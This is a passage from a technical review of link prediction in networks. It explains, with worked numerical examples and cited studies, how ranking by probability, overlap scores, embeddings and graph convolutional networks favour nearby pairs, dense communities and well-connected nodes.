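*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) describes the same effect in film recommendations. Steck calls a list calibrated when its mix of genres matches the mix in the user's history. A list can be badly calibrated in this sense even if it is ranked by calibrated probabilities.

His example is a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. With no information beyond these shares, a system that always predicts romance is right 70% of the time. One that picks between the genres at random in a 70:30 ratio is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

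The most accurate list of ten films for this user is all romance, even though films within a genre differ in popularity. Using MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, Steck estimated that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so the tenth romance film is still more likely to be watched than the most popular action film.

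Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, worked out how quickly probabilities have to fall for the other genre to appear in the list. In one of their models, the probability that a user who wants a genre likes its i-th best film falls roughly as i^(−α). The most accurate list includes films from each genre down to the same cut-off probability. If the user wants a genre with probability s, the number of its films in a long list is therefore proportional to s^(1/α). For the 70:30 user, the shares are as follows.

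| α | Romance in the most accurate long list |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% |

The list exaggerates the user's main interest when probabilities fall slowly (α < 1) and understates it when they fall quickly (α > 1). It matches the user's mix of interests only at α = 1. Steck's probabilities fall by a factor of 2.1 over ten films, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32 and would make a long list about 93% romance.

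Variation within a type can remove the conflict in networks too. Suppose that 200 of the 200,000 far pairs have a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the two people have just joined the same office, and the rest have about 0.0005 each. The far pairs still produce about 200 edges and average 0.001. But a predictor that can identify the 200 promising pairs will rank them first and fill the other 300 places with near pairs. That list has exactly the 60:40 mix, and its expected precision is 38%, higher than the all-near list's. I chose the numbers to make the match exact, but in general, precision and a faithful mix conflict when edge types differ in base rate and the probabilities within each type vary too little for the types to overlap.

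Steck's experiment on about ten million film plays suggests that real data often have some overlap. Among the 10% of users whose lists matched their histories worst, documentaries made up about 3% of the films watched but almost none of the top 50 recommendations. Steck adjusted every user's list towards the genres in their history and measured the remaining mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. One setting halved the mismatch in lists of 50, from 0.185 to 0.092, while the share of held-out plays in the lists barely fell, from 0.464 to 0.463. In lists of ten, the same setting cut that share from 0.209 to 0.170. A shorter list has less room for minor interests, so including each one lowers the share more.

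Restoring the mix can even improve accuracy when the original scores are poor. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues adjusted the mix of content on Spotify's home page to the user's context in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025). Precision and engagement both rose, particularly for under-represented types such as podcasts. The ranking principle rules out such a gain only when the original probabilities are right.

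A list with the right overall mix can still have the wrong mix near the top. If all 300 near pairs come before the 200 far ones, anyone who stops reading after 300 sees only near pairs. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos therefore give higher positions more weight when calculating a list's mix in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023).

*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) applied this goal to link prediction by proposing that the predicted edges match the mix of social groups in the existing network. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) points out that this keeps a predictor from amplifying an imbalance but doesn't correct one already in the network.

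### Wrong scores and skewed data

Sorting by base rate is only one reason a method can predict too many edges of one type. The scores can also be wrong for a particular type, and the training data can misrepresent how common each type is.

Scores that are too high for every type of edge don't necessarily change the mix, because the pairs can stay in the same order. Nascimento, Mesquita and colleagues (2024) found in *In-n-Out* that graph neural networks often overstate the probability of an edge. In the PubMed citation network, one model gave some pairs a probability of about 60%, but fewer than 5% of those pairs were edges.

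Training on equal numbers of edges and non-edges, as Sinha and colleagues did, can cause this kind of error. The near/far example has 401 non-edges for every edge, so balanced training multiplies the predicted odds of every pair by 401. A model would give near pairs a probability of 0.994 and far pairs 0.286. Both are much too high, but the near pairs still rank first, so the top 500 would be the same.

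An error that affects one type of pair more than another can change how the pairs are ranked. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs inside communities, each with a true probability of 0.2, and 1,000 pairs between communities, each with a true probability of 0.25. About 450 edges will appear, 44% of them internal. If the predictor wrongly gives the internal pairs a probability of 0.3 but gets the others right, its top 450 pairs will all be internal, and about 20% of them will become edges.

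*Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings* (2025) identifies one cause of such errors. Networks with different densities can have the same embeddings, and the common dot-product score reproduces the densest of these networks. Small, sparse communities in particular come out too dense, both in theory and in real networks.

A researcher's choice of negative samples can skew the training data. Suppose a model trains on the 500 edges from the near/far example and 500 non-edges, 400 of them near pairs chosen as harder cases. The near training pairs are then 300 edges and 400 non-edges, so the model would estimate a probability of 0.43 that a near pair forms an edge. The far training pairs are 200 edges and 100 non-edges, so the estimate for a far pair would be 0.67. The model would rank all the far pairs first, and its top 500 would contain an average of 0.5 correct predictions.

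The recorded edges can also be unrepresentative. For example, two types of friendship might each occur in 20% of possible pairs, while a survey records 90% of the first type and 20% of the second. The recorded network would then show friendships in 18% and 4% of those pairs. But among pairs with no recorded friendship, the formula from García-Pérez and colleagues gives a 2.4% chance of a missing one for the first type and 17% for the second. A model that learned from the recorded edges would wrongly rank pairs of the first type higher.

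### Checking calibration within each edge type

Measuring calibration separately for each type distinguishes distortion caused by sorting from distortion caused by wrong scores. After correcting the scores for any balanced sampling, the researcher groups the test pairs of one type by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of its pairs that are really edges.

In the near/far example, the scores match how often pairs become edges. The near pairs score 0.3 and 300 of 1,000 become edges, while the far pairs score 0.001 and 200 of 200,000 do. The excess of near pairs among the predictions therefore comes from choosing the highest-scoring pairs. In the community example, the internal pairs score 0.3 but only 20% become edges, so their scores are too high.

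Correcting those scores raises precision from 20% to 25%, but the mix is still distorted. The top 450 pairs now all run between communities, and the bias towards internal edges goes from +56 points to −44. Picking the highest-scoring pairs favours edges between communities here, an effect that the wrong scores had masked.

Restoring the mix makes predictions less useful, but correcting scores for each type doesn't. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) states more generally that predictions can be made equally trustworthy for any set of subgroups without becoming less useful. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) developed algorithms that predict edges in growing networks, with probabilities calibrated for each pair of demographic groups.

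The check can miss skew in the data if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Randomly hidden edges are usually more likely than future edges to join nodes at distance two, so a predictor could be well calibrated on hidden edges and still overstate the probability that nearby pairs will link in the future. Detecting this requires edges from a later period or from an independent record.

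The check also needs large samples for rare types. We would expect ten edges among 10,000 far pairs, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about three.

A predictor can pass the calibration check even when the excess is avoidable. For example, a predictor that gives every far pair a probability of 0.001 can be calibrated by type even if 200 of those pairs are much more likely to form links than the rest. Better information about individual pairs could improve both its precision and its mix.

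The fraction@k curves of Sinha and colleagues combine all these sources. The researchers suggested training separate classifiers for pairs at distance two and pairs farther apart, which could correct scores that are wrong for one type. But if both sets of probabilities go into a single ranking, sorting will still favour the type with the higher base rate.

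## The preference for nearby nodes and shared communities

Nearby pairs of nodes are more likely to become edges, so a predictor that sorts pairs by probability lists too many of them. Most methods also favour nearby pairs before sorting, in the way they compute scores.

### Where neighbour counts stop

On the seven-node graph, common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation all gave zero to every pair beyond distance two. They do the same in any network, however the common neighbours are weighted. A ranking by any of these scores therefore lists every distance-two pair first, followed by all the other pairs tied at zero. Fraction@k for distance two stays at 1 until the distance-two pairs run out, which in a large network takes far more predictions than anyone would make.

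In the Facebook and co-authorship networks of the 2018 experiment, the tie includes few of the real edges, but in sparser networks it can include most of them. *Revisiting Link Prediction* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, where papers have about three to five edges on average. It uses Hits@10, the share of hidden edges that score higher than the tenth-highest non-edge in the test sample. Common neighbours, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation order pairs differently, but their Hits@10 results are the same to two decimal places, at 42.69% on Cora, 35.16% on Citeseer and 27.93% on Pubmed.

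The likely explanation is that fewer than ten of the sampled non-edges had a shared neighbour. The tenth-highest non-edge would then have scored zero, and each method would have ranked a hidden edge above it exactly when the edge's two papers had a shared neighbour. If so, 57% of the hidden edges in Cora, 65% in Citeseer and 72% in Pubmed joined papers with no shared neighbour, and overlap scores could not distinguish them from random pairs.

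### How longer routes fade

The Katz index breaks the tie by counting longer routes, but each extra step multiplies a route's weight by β. One shared neighbour therefore adds β² to a pair's score, and one route of length three adds β³. With β = 0.1, a pair with no shared neighbours needs ten routes of length three to match a single shared neighbour, and with β = 0.01 it needs a hundred.

Overall, the discount outweighs the greater number of long routes. The number of routes of length l in a network grows roughly like λˡ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and the Katz sum is finite only if β is below 1/λ. The total contribution of each length is therefore about βλ times that of the length before, and βλ is always less than 1. For the seven-node graph, λ is about 2.39, so β has to stay below about 0.42.

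Random-walk scores fall with distance for a similar reason. Personalised PageRank starts a walker at x, returns it to x with a fixed probability at each step, and scores y by the share of time the walker spends there. The walker's probability is also split among the neighbours of each node it passes. On the seven-node graph, a walker from A reaches D in two steps with probability 1/8, E in three steps with probability 1/16 and F in four steps with probability 1/32. A 15% chance of returning to the start at each step lowers these values to 0.090, 0.038 and 0.016.

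Mao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for giving less weight to long routes. Their model, like that of Shi and Meyer, connects nodes that are close in a hidden space. Having many routes between two nodes limits how far apart they can be, but the same number of longer routes sets a looser limit. Short routes are therefore better evidence that two nodes are close, wherever a network has enough of them.

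The benchmark results fit this. Katz scored 51.6% on Cora, 57.4% on Citeseer and 42.2% on Pubmed, well ahead of common neighbours on each. On a US power grid, where the average station has fewer than three lines, Katz scored 29.9% and common neighbours 12.9%. But on a network of drug interactions with an average degree of 626, both scored 17.73%, presumably because paths of length two already determined the ranking.

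Kalyani and colleagues found something similar when they tested pairs at distance two separately. On most datasets, scores that use the whole network, such as Katz, were not significantly better than the overlap scores. Learned methods beat both on almost every dataset. At distance three, they compared only the whole-network scores and the learned methods.

Shi and Meyer extended their hyperbolic model to longer paths and derived degree-based weights for path counts and for the Katz index. They also proposed hyperbolic graph distance, a version of shortest-path distance that estimates the similarity of distant nodes more accurately than the number of steps does.

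### Why dense communities fill the top ranks

Suppose a network has 1,000 people in 20 communities of 50. Within a community, 30% of pairs have an edge, and between communities 0.5% do. That gives about 7,350 internal edges and 2,375 cross-community edges, so about 24% of the edges connect different communities.

Two people in the same community share about 4.3 neighbours on average, and two people in different communities share 0.17. About 64% of same-community pairs share at least four neighbours, compared with 0.003% of cross-community pairs. Among unconnected pairs, about 11,000 same-community pairs and 14 cross-community pairs share at least four. The common-neighbours method would rank all of these pairs first, and only about one in 800 crosses between communities.

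Much of this excess comes from sorting, since two nodes in the same community are 60 times as likely to have an edge in this network as two nodes in different communities. Counting shared neighbours adds a further distortion, because the count depends on the square of a community's density. If a community has s members and a share p of its pairs are connected, two members have about (s − 2)p² shared neighbours within it.

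| Community | Chance of an edge | Average shared neighbours | Pairs with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 members, dense | 30% | 4.3 | 64% |
| 50 members, sparse | 10% | 0.48 | 0.14% |
| 200 members, sparse | 10% | 2.0 | 14% |

Edges are three times as common in the dense community as in the sparse community of the same size, but pairs with at least four shared neighbours are more than 400 times as common. Pairs in the two sparse communities are equally likely to have an edge, but those in the larger one share four times as many neighbours. The pairs with the most shared neighbours will therefore come mostly from the largest and densest communities. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that the bias towards internal edges was strongest among the first few predictions.

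### Why learned vectors lean the same way

The random walks that train embeddings such as node2vec produce much the same preference as counting shared neighbours. In the network of 20 communities, about 76% of a person's edges stay inside their community, so a walk usually takes several steps to leave. Walks that leave spread over the 950 people outside.

| Steps from the start | Chance of being in the starting community | Chance of being at a given member, relative to a given outsider |
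|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 26 times |
| 5 | 27% | 7 times |
| 10 | 10% | 2 times |

Training on nodes that occur within a few steps of each other pulls members of a community together. A longer window weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Comparing node vectors by their dot product strengthens the preference. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. If x, y and z have length 1, and x and y each have a dot product of 0.9 with z, then the dot product of x and y is at least 0.62. Two nodes that are both very similar to a third must therefore be fairly similar to each other, so the predictor tends to favour edges that complete triangles.

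A graph convolutional network favours nearby nodes because it averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours. In the seven-node graph, A and B combine the same three vectors (those of A, B and H) with the same weights, so their vectors are identical after one layer. After two layers, C and F, which are four steps apart, have used information from only one common node, D. Nodes five or more steps apart have used none in common, so such pairs can score highly only through similar node features.

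Community membership is probably also the most reproducible part of an embedding. In *On the Surprising Behaviour of node2vec*, Hacker and Rieck (2022) ran node2vec ten times with each of several settings on a network of characters from *Les Misérables*. The vectors differed significantly in 77% to 90% of their comparisons between settings, depending on the measure, but earlier studies they discuss found that the clusters stayed nearly the same. Changing the settings can therefore reorder the pairs within a community without removing the general preference for such pairs.

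### Triangles that low-dimensional vectors lose

Although the dot product tends to complete triangles, embeddings reproduce very few of the triangles among low-degree nodes. In *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) studied a model in which each node has one vector, and the probability of an edge is the dot product of its endpoints' vectors, cut off at 0 and 1. They proved that if a network of n nodes contains at least Δn triangles among nodes of degree at most c, then for fixed Δ and c the number of dimensions must grow almost in proportion to n.

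The proof is simpler when all the vectors have the same length L.

1. No dot product exceeds L², so no edge has a probability above L². Nodes of degree at most c have at most about c²n pairs of neighbours that a third edge could join. It follows that Δn ≤ L²c²n, and L is at least √Δ/c.
2. Because degrees are low, most of the dot products between different nodes must be small. The squares of all the dot products, including each vector's with itself, add up to at most about cn(1 + L⁴).
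3. The table of all dot products has L² in each of its n diagonal entries. A general result about matrices says that the number of dimensions is at least the square of the diagonal's sum divided by the sum of all squared entries.

Putting the three steps together gives

dimensions ≥ (nL²)² / (cn(1 + L⁴)) ≥ (n/c) · Δ² / (Δ² + c⁴)

The vectors must be long to make triangles and must point in many different directions to keep degrees low, which takes many dimensions. With c = 10 and Δ = 10, the minimum is only about n/1,010. That is roughly 990 dimensions for a million nodes but 4 for a network of 4,000, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the usual 128 dimensions in a small network.

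Seshadhri and colleagues reduced four real networks to 100 dimensions each with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and generated 100 networks from the result. These reproduced the degrees and the total number of triangles well, but had 100 to 1,000 times too few triangles among low-degree nodes. Vectors from node2vec failed in the same way. On the Facebook network of about 4,000 people, even 1,000 dimensions were not enough to reproduce these triangles, and 2,000 brought their number only to within a factor of ten.

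An extreme case shows how this could affect predictions. Suppose a network consists of 100 separate groups of 50 friends and 10,000 separate groups of five, and everyone in a group knows everyone else. Each large group contributes an eigenvalue of 49 to the adjacency matrix, and each small group contributes 4. A 100-dimensional approximation keeps the 100 largest eigenvalues, so it reproduces the large groups and gives every pair in the small groups a score of zero. If a few friendships were missing from the data, the approximation could find only those in the large groups. Real networks are less tidy, but a method can still predict too many edges in large communities and miss edges in small ones.

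Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and others replied in the same year that the limit comes from the model. Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, give each node two vectors and score a pair by the product of one node's first vector and the other's second. Three dimensions are then enough for any number of separate groups. They place the nodes on a line, with the members of a group almost at the same point and different groups more than two units apart. For nodes at positions a and b, the score is

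2 − (a − b)² = (2 − a²)·1 + 1·(−b²) + (2a)·b

The right-hand side is a dot product of two three-dimensional vectors. This score is close to 2 for nodes in the same group, so the cut-off makes an edge certain, and negative for nodes in different groups, so there is no edge. They also reproduced real networks exactly, using 16 dimensions for Cora, 48 for Pubmed and 32 for a physics co-authorship network.

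This shows that low dimension alone doesn't prevent triangles, but it is weaker evidence about prediction. Chanpuriya and colleagues show that any network with maximum degree c, even a random one, can be represented exactly in 2c + 1 dimensions, and they warn that a perfect fit may be overfitting. An embedding that reproduces every recorded edge and non-edge treats the missing edges as absent. Methods such as node2vec learn two vectors per node, but link predictors usually keep only one, so the failures in the experiments remain relevant to common practice.

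### Edges that come from features

Some edges have little to do with the surrounding network. Two researchers may start working together because they study the same subject, even if they have no colleague in common. Mao and colleagues distinguish three sources of edges and use a simple score to represent each:

- local structure, measured by common neighbours
- global structure, measured by Katz
- feature similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two nodes' feature vectors

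The three scores rank different edges highest. On ogbl-collab, a co-authorship network with 235,868 authors and about 1.3 million edges, two scores of the same kind shared 64% to 85% of their top-ranked pairs, while scores of different kinds shared almost none.

The table gives the share of hidden edges that each method found, measured by Hits@10 for the citation networks and by Hits@50, which has a looser cutoff, for ogbl-collab.

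| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbl-collab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 42.7% | 35.2% | 27.9% | 61.4% |
| Katz | 51.6% | 57.4% | 42.2% | 64.3% |
| Feature similarity | 47.1% | 48.2% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| GCN | 66.1% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 63.7% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| NeoGNN | 64.1% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 66.1% |
| BUDDY | 59.5% | 80.0% | 46.6% | 64.6% |
| NCNC | 75.1% | 82.6% | 61.9% | 66.0% |

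GCN and GraphSAGE are general-purpose graph neural networks that build a vector for each node separately. NeoGNN, BUDDY and NCNC are designed for link prediction and also use the overlap between the two nodes' neighbourhoods. Feature similarity alone beats common neighbours on the citation networks. It is much weaker on ogbl-collab, where common neighbours beats both general-purpose networks and the specialised models score five to seven points higher than GraphSAGE.

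To see where the gain came from, Mao and colleagues separated the ogbl-collab edges that only a structural score predicted correctly from those that only feature similarity predicted correctly. The specialised models were generally better than GraphSAGE on the structural edges and worse on the feature edges, and a comparison with GCN gave a similar result. The overall score therefore hides the loss on feature edges.

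Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict during training. In their model, for a given hidden distance between two nodes, the more neighbours the nodes share, the less similar their features are. Intuitively, two people who have many friends in common but still aren't friends are probably quite different. A single network therefore receives contradictory signals about what makes an edge likely. They split one specialised model, SEAL, into separate networks for features and structure, which reduced the loss on feature edges and raised the overall score on ogbl-collab by about one point.

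The experiment is more convincing than the theory. The theoretical model treats feature similarity as an independent source of extra edges, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the correlation between features and structure. In a network with strong homophily, people with many friends in common are often alike. The experiment, however, measures accuracy within each type of edge, not the mix of types at the top of the ranking. A model that scores feature-driven edges too low would probably also place too few of them at the top, but confirming this would require a fraction@k curve.

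### Proteins that share partners

Shared neighbours are poor evidence that two proteins interact. Proteins bind if their surfaces fit together, which doesn't require them to be alike. In *Network-based prediction of protein interactions*, Kovács, Luck and colleagues (2019) found that the more partners two proteins shared, as measured by Jaccard similarity, the less likely they were to interact. This held in all the protein networks they examined, from seven organisms.

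Suppose protein X binds A, B, C and D, and protein Y binds A, B and C. X and Y probably share partners because their binding surfaces are similar. Similar surfaces don't usually fit each other, but Y may well bind D, since X does. Of the network's eight candidate pairs, the common-neighbours method ranks X–Y first, with three shared partners, and Y–D last, with none.

Routes of length three pick out the right pair. Y and D have three of them (Y–A–X–D, Y–B–X–D and Y–C–X–D), and no other candidate pair has any. The score that Kovács and colleagues propose, L3, adds up these routes and gives less weight to those that pass through high-degree proteins:

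L3: the sum of 1/√(k(u)·k(v)) over all routes x–u–v–y

For Y–D this is 3/√(2 × 4), or about 1.06, and for the other seven pairs it is zero.

Kovács and colleagues hid half the interactions in four human protein networks and found that L3 was two to three times as precise as common neighbours. In one network, common neighbours did worse than on a randomised network with the same degrees. Among routes of length two to eight, those of length three predicted best. Other odd lengths also did well, because a longer route can follow a route of length three and retrace some of its steps.

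They then tested the top 500 L3 predictions in the laboratory. Of the pairs that gave a clear result, 90% interacted, compared with 91% of a sample of known interactions and none of the random pairs. The best earlier network method reached 34%.

*Assessment of community efforts to advance network-based prediction of protein–protein interactions* (Wang, Madeddu and colleagues, 2023) supports the general idea, though with a lower confirmation rate. It tested 26 methods on six networks from four organisms, and the best were similarity scores designed around the way proteins interact. Laboratory tests of 3,276 human pairs, drawn from the top 500 predictions of each of the seven best methods, confirmed 1,177, or 36%. That isn't directly comparable with the 90%, which leaves out inconclusive tests. The study also isn't fully independent, since Kovács took part in it.

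Routes of length three have a smaller advantage outside biology. *Link prediction via linear optimization* (2018) reports that counting them predicted missing edges better than counting common neighbours in a study of 24 networks of many kinds. *Experimental analyses on 2-hop-based and 3-hop-based link prediction algorithms* (Zhou, Lee and Wang, 2019) compared the two approaches on 128 networks and found that scores based on length three did better about 56% of the time, though the best score still depended on the network. Katz's discount on longer routes is thus an assumption that suits some networks and not others. *Protein Interface Complementarity and Gene Duplication Improve Link Prediction of Protein-Protein Interaction* traces this assumption to social networks, where people tend to form ties with those already close to them.

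The accuracy of embeddings similarly depends on the network. *GLEE* (2019) compared several embeddings on networks with different clustering coefficients, which measure how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Node2vec became more accurate as clustering increased. On networks with little clustering, including a protein interaction network, the GLEE embedding or a variant of it based on paths of length three performed best. That variant became less accurate as clustering increased.

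## The preference for well-connected nodes

Hubs have many edges, so any good method will predict many edges to them. The heuristics in the 2018 experiment still predicted too many. The classifier's inputs included both nodes' degrees and the preferential attachment score, which explains part of the excess. The common neighbours score also depends on degree, although it seems to measure only how close two nodes are.

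### Shared neighbours by chance

Two people with 500 friends each may well have a few friends in common even if nothing else connects them. In *Vertex similarity in networks*, Leicht, Holme and Newman calculated how many neighbours two nodes would share by chance if every node kept its degree but the connections were otherwise random. For nodes x and y in a network of n nodes and m edges, the calculation has four steps.

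1. The m edges have 2m ends. Each edge that leaves x must finish at one of them, and k(y) of them belong to y. The expected number of edges between x and y is therefore k(x)k(y)/2m.
2. In the same way, the expected number of edges between x and a third node z is k(x)k(z)/2m. Such an edge uses one of z's ends and leaves k(z) − 1, so the expected number of edges from z on to y is (k(z) − 1)k(y)/2m.
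3. The product of these two numbers is the expected number of two-step routes from x to y through z. Summing over all z gives k(x)k(y)/(2m)² times the sum of k(z)(k(z) − 1).
4. Write ⟨k⟩ for the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ for the mean of the squared degrees. The sum is then n(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), and 2m is n⟨k⟩.

Putting these together gives

expected common neighbours = (k(x)k(y) / 2m) · (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

The second fraction is the same for every pair, so chance alone makes the common-neighbours score rank pairs, on average, by the product of their degrees, as preferential attachment does.

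Suppose a network has 1,000 hubs with 45 edges each and 9,000 ordinary nodes with 5 edges each. The mean degree is 9 and the mean squared degree is 225, so the second fraction is 24. If every node had 9 edges, the fraction would be 8, because there would be no hubs for a random edge to lead to.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Chance of an edge | Share of all edges | Expected common neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
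| Two hubs | 0.5 million | 2.25% | 25% | 0.54 |
| A hub and an ordinary node | 9 million | 0.25% | 50% | 0.06 |
| Two ordinary nodes | 40.5 million | 0.03% | 25% | 0.007 |

About 1,100 unconnected pairs of hubs will share at least four neighbours, compared with about five pairs of a hub and an ordinary node. The first thousand predictions would therefore almost all be pairs of hubs. But if new edges follow the same pattern as the old ones, only a quarter will join two hubs.

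Sorting explains much of this excess, because two hubs are the pair most likely to link in this network. But the number of common neighbours is misleading when edges also depend on something besides degree. Two ordinary nodes that share two neighbours have 300 times as many as expected by chance, while two hubs that share four have about seven times as many. The common-neighbours method ranks the hubs higher, even though there is much stronger evidence of affinity between the ordinary nodes.

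### Correcting the count for degree

Adamic-Adar and resource allocation give less weight to shared neighbours with many edges, but they make no allowance for the degrees of x and y. Dividing each term in step 3 by k(z) gives the expected resource allocation score in a random network:

(k(x)k(y) / 2m) · (⟨k⟩ − 1) / ⟨k⟩

This is also proportional to the product of the degrees. In the example, a pair of hubs scores on average 81 times as high as a pair of ordinary nodes, the same ratio as for common neighbours.

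Jaccard divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours the two nodes have. It still favours hubs on average, but not at the top of its ranking. The average score for two hubs is about nine times that for two ordinary nodes. But two ordinary nodes that share two neighbours score 2/8, or 0.25, and two hubs would need to share 18 of their 45 neighbours to match that. About 900 ordinary pairs share two neighbours by chance, and they would fill the first 900 places with no hubs among them, although 75% of the edges include a hub.

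Leicht and colleagues removed the effect of degree by dividing the number of common neighbours by k(x)k(y), the product of the endpoints' degrees. This index was inaccurate overall in Lü and Zhou's comparison, which suggests that the endpoints' degrees are useful for predicting links.

The hyperbolic model of Shi and Meyer, where popular nodes lie near the centre, gives a reason why well-connected nodes might be more likely to link to each other. Under their approximate distance formula, two nodes have an edge when the angle between them is smaller than a fixed multiple of the product of their degrees, k(x)k(y). Of two pairs at the same angle, the pair with the higher product is therefore more likely to have an edge. A predictor should prefer hubs to some extent, and it is biased only when its preference is stronger than the actual tendency of edges in the network to involve hubs.

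### How random walks take in degree

A random walker reaches a node by one of its edges, so nodes with more edges get more visits. In the long run, the share of time spent at a node is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. On the seven-node graph, H gets 4/14 of the visits, or 29%, and C gets 7%. DeepWalk and node2vec start the same number of walks at every node, but later steps still visit the hubs more often.

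Kojaku, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Residual2Vec*, showed that the training procedure can cancel this effect. Training compares the nodes that a walk from x really visits with negative samples drawn at random. Let p₀(y) be the frequency with which y serves as a negative sample. With enough data, the procedure fits the model

probability of visiting y from x = p₀(y) · exp(score of x and y) / Z(x)

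where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score therefore measures how much more often walks from x reach y than p₀ alone would predict. If p₀ is proportional to degree, the baseline already accounts for the extra visits to hubs, and the score leaves them out.

In the random network above, walks reach a node with 45 edges nine times as often as a node with five. The table shows how much of this advantage remains in the score.

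| How often a node serves as a negative sample | Method | Advantage left in exp(score) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its degree | NetMF, which factorises a matrix | none |
| In proportion to its degree to the power 0.75 | node2vec | 1.7 times |
| As often as any other node | DeepWalk, in effect | 9 times |

DeepWalk's original training uses no negative samples, but Kojaku and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the case in the last row. Their method, residual2vec, lets the researcher choose the baseline. The small remainder for node2vec is consistent with the 2018 experiment, where node2vec did not clearly over-produce or under-produce hub edges. The two results are only loosely comparable, though, because Sinha and colleagues fed the vectors to a classifier, which could itself learn to use degree.

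Whether an embedding should leave out degree is a separate question. *A Broader Picture of Random-walk Based Graph Embedding* (Huang, Silva and Singh, 2021) compares two quantities that an embedding can reproduce. Let π(x) be the share of time a long walk spends at x, and let r be how many times more often than average a walk from x reaches y.

pointwise mutual information: log r

autocovariance: π(x)π(y)(r − 1)

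The first is the usual choice, and it depends on degree only through r. The second also grows with the degrees of both nodes. If r is 3, the first is 1.1 for any pair, while the second is 625 times as large for two nodes with 100 edges each as for two nodes with four edges each.

Huang and colleagues hid 20% of the edges in networks such as airline routes, political blogs and citations, and ranked candidate pairs by dot product. They found that vectors based on autocovariance reached up to twice the precision of those based on mutual information, and attributed the gain to a better match with the uneven degrees of real networks. Kojaku and colleagues instead improved link prediction by removing the influence of degree. The two studies compared different methods on mostly different networks, so they don't establish when using degree helps.

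A dot product also depends on the length of the vectors. *Event Embedding of Protein Networks* (2026) reports that in a DeepWalk embedding of a protein network, nodes with higher degree tended to have shorter vectors, with a correlation of −0.80 between degree and length. The paper's explanation is that hubs appear more often in the walks, so training updates their vectors more often and shrinks them. Hubs also lay 2.7 times closer to the centre of the embedding than random proteins. Short vectors keep dot products near zero, so in such an embedding strong predictions for hubs would be less likely.

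### Why a GCN scores well-connected pairs higher

The weights in a GCN depend on degree even before training. In *Networked Inequality*, Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024) derived the consequences. Their theorem covers dot-product scores for two nodes in the same social group, such as a research field or a home country. It uses the within-group degree k̂(x), the number of neighbours x has in its own group.

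1. They simplify the network to a linear one. A GCN's non-linear function blocks some signals and lets others pass. They assume that each route through the network is open independently of the others, with the same probability for all nodes in a group. They also assume that the remaining error averages out to zero, which is plausible if the node features are small. The expected vector of x is then a weighted sum of every node's transformed features.
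2. They assume that groups have few edges between them and that each group is well mixed inside, so that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in it. After all the layers, the weight that x gives to y is then approximately √(k̂(x)k̂(y)) divided by the sum of the within-group degrees.
3. The part of this weight that depends on x is the same for every y, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is a vector g that all nodes in the group share, and the vector of x is approximately √k̂(x) · g.
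4. The score of a pair is the dot product of two such vectors:

expected score ≈ C · √(k̂(x)k̂(y))

where C is the squared length of g, multiplied by a constant for the group. All the vectors in a group point the same way, and they differ only in length. Within the group, the ranking is therefore the same as under preferential attachment, although the network also had the node features to work with.

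Take a group where C is 0.1. The last column converts the score to a probability in the usual way.

| Within-group degrees | Square root of the product | Score | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 100 and 4 | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

Increasing one node's number of neighbours from four to 100 multiplies the pair's score by five. Subramonian and colleagues point out that a GCN tends to be overconfident about pairs of well-connected nodes.

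The theorem also gives an upper bound on the approximation's error, but the bound is loose. Suppose a group has 1,000 nodes, each with 100 neighbours in the group. The approximate weight in step 2 is 100/100,000, or 0.001. For a two-layer network, the error bound includes the square of an eigenvalue that measures how quickly a random walk mixes. If the edges are placed at random, that square is about 0.04, or 40 times the weight. The case for the formula therefore depends on how well it matches trained networks.

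### The test on ten networks

Subramonian and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs ten times on each of ten networks: four citation networks, two co-authorship networks, a network of Asian users of the music site LastFM and three networks of players on the streaming site Twitch. The networks had between 4,230 and 34,493 nodes. The researchers used classes such as research topics or home countries as the social groups. For test pairs within a group, both edges and non-edges, they compared the score from the formula with the GCN's actual score.

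The formula predicted the scores well on most of the networks, with the English-language Twitch network as the main exception. With four layers, the correlation was at least 0.75 on nine of the ten networks. The researchers estimated the theory's constant separately for each group by fitting a line to the GCN's scores, so the match supports the predicted pattern of scores within groups but not the scores' overall size.

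The formula failed in three situations:

- It never gives a negative score, but the GCNs gave some pairs in the same group negative scores. In those cases the network seems to have relied on differences between the nodes' features.
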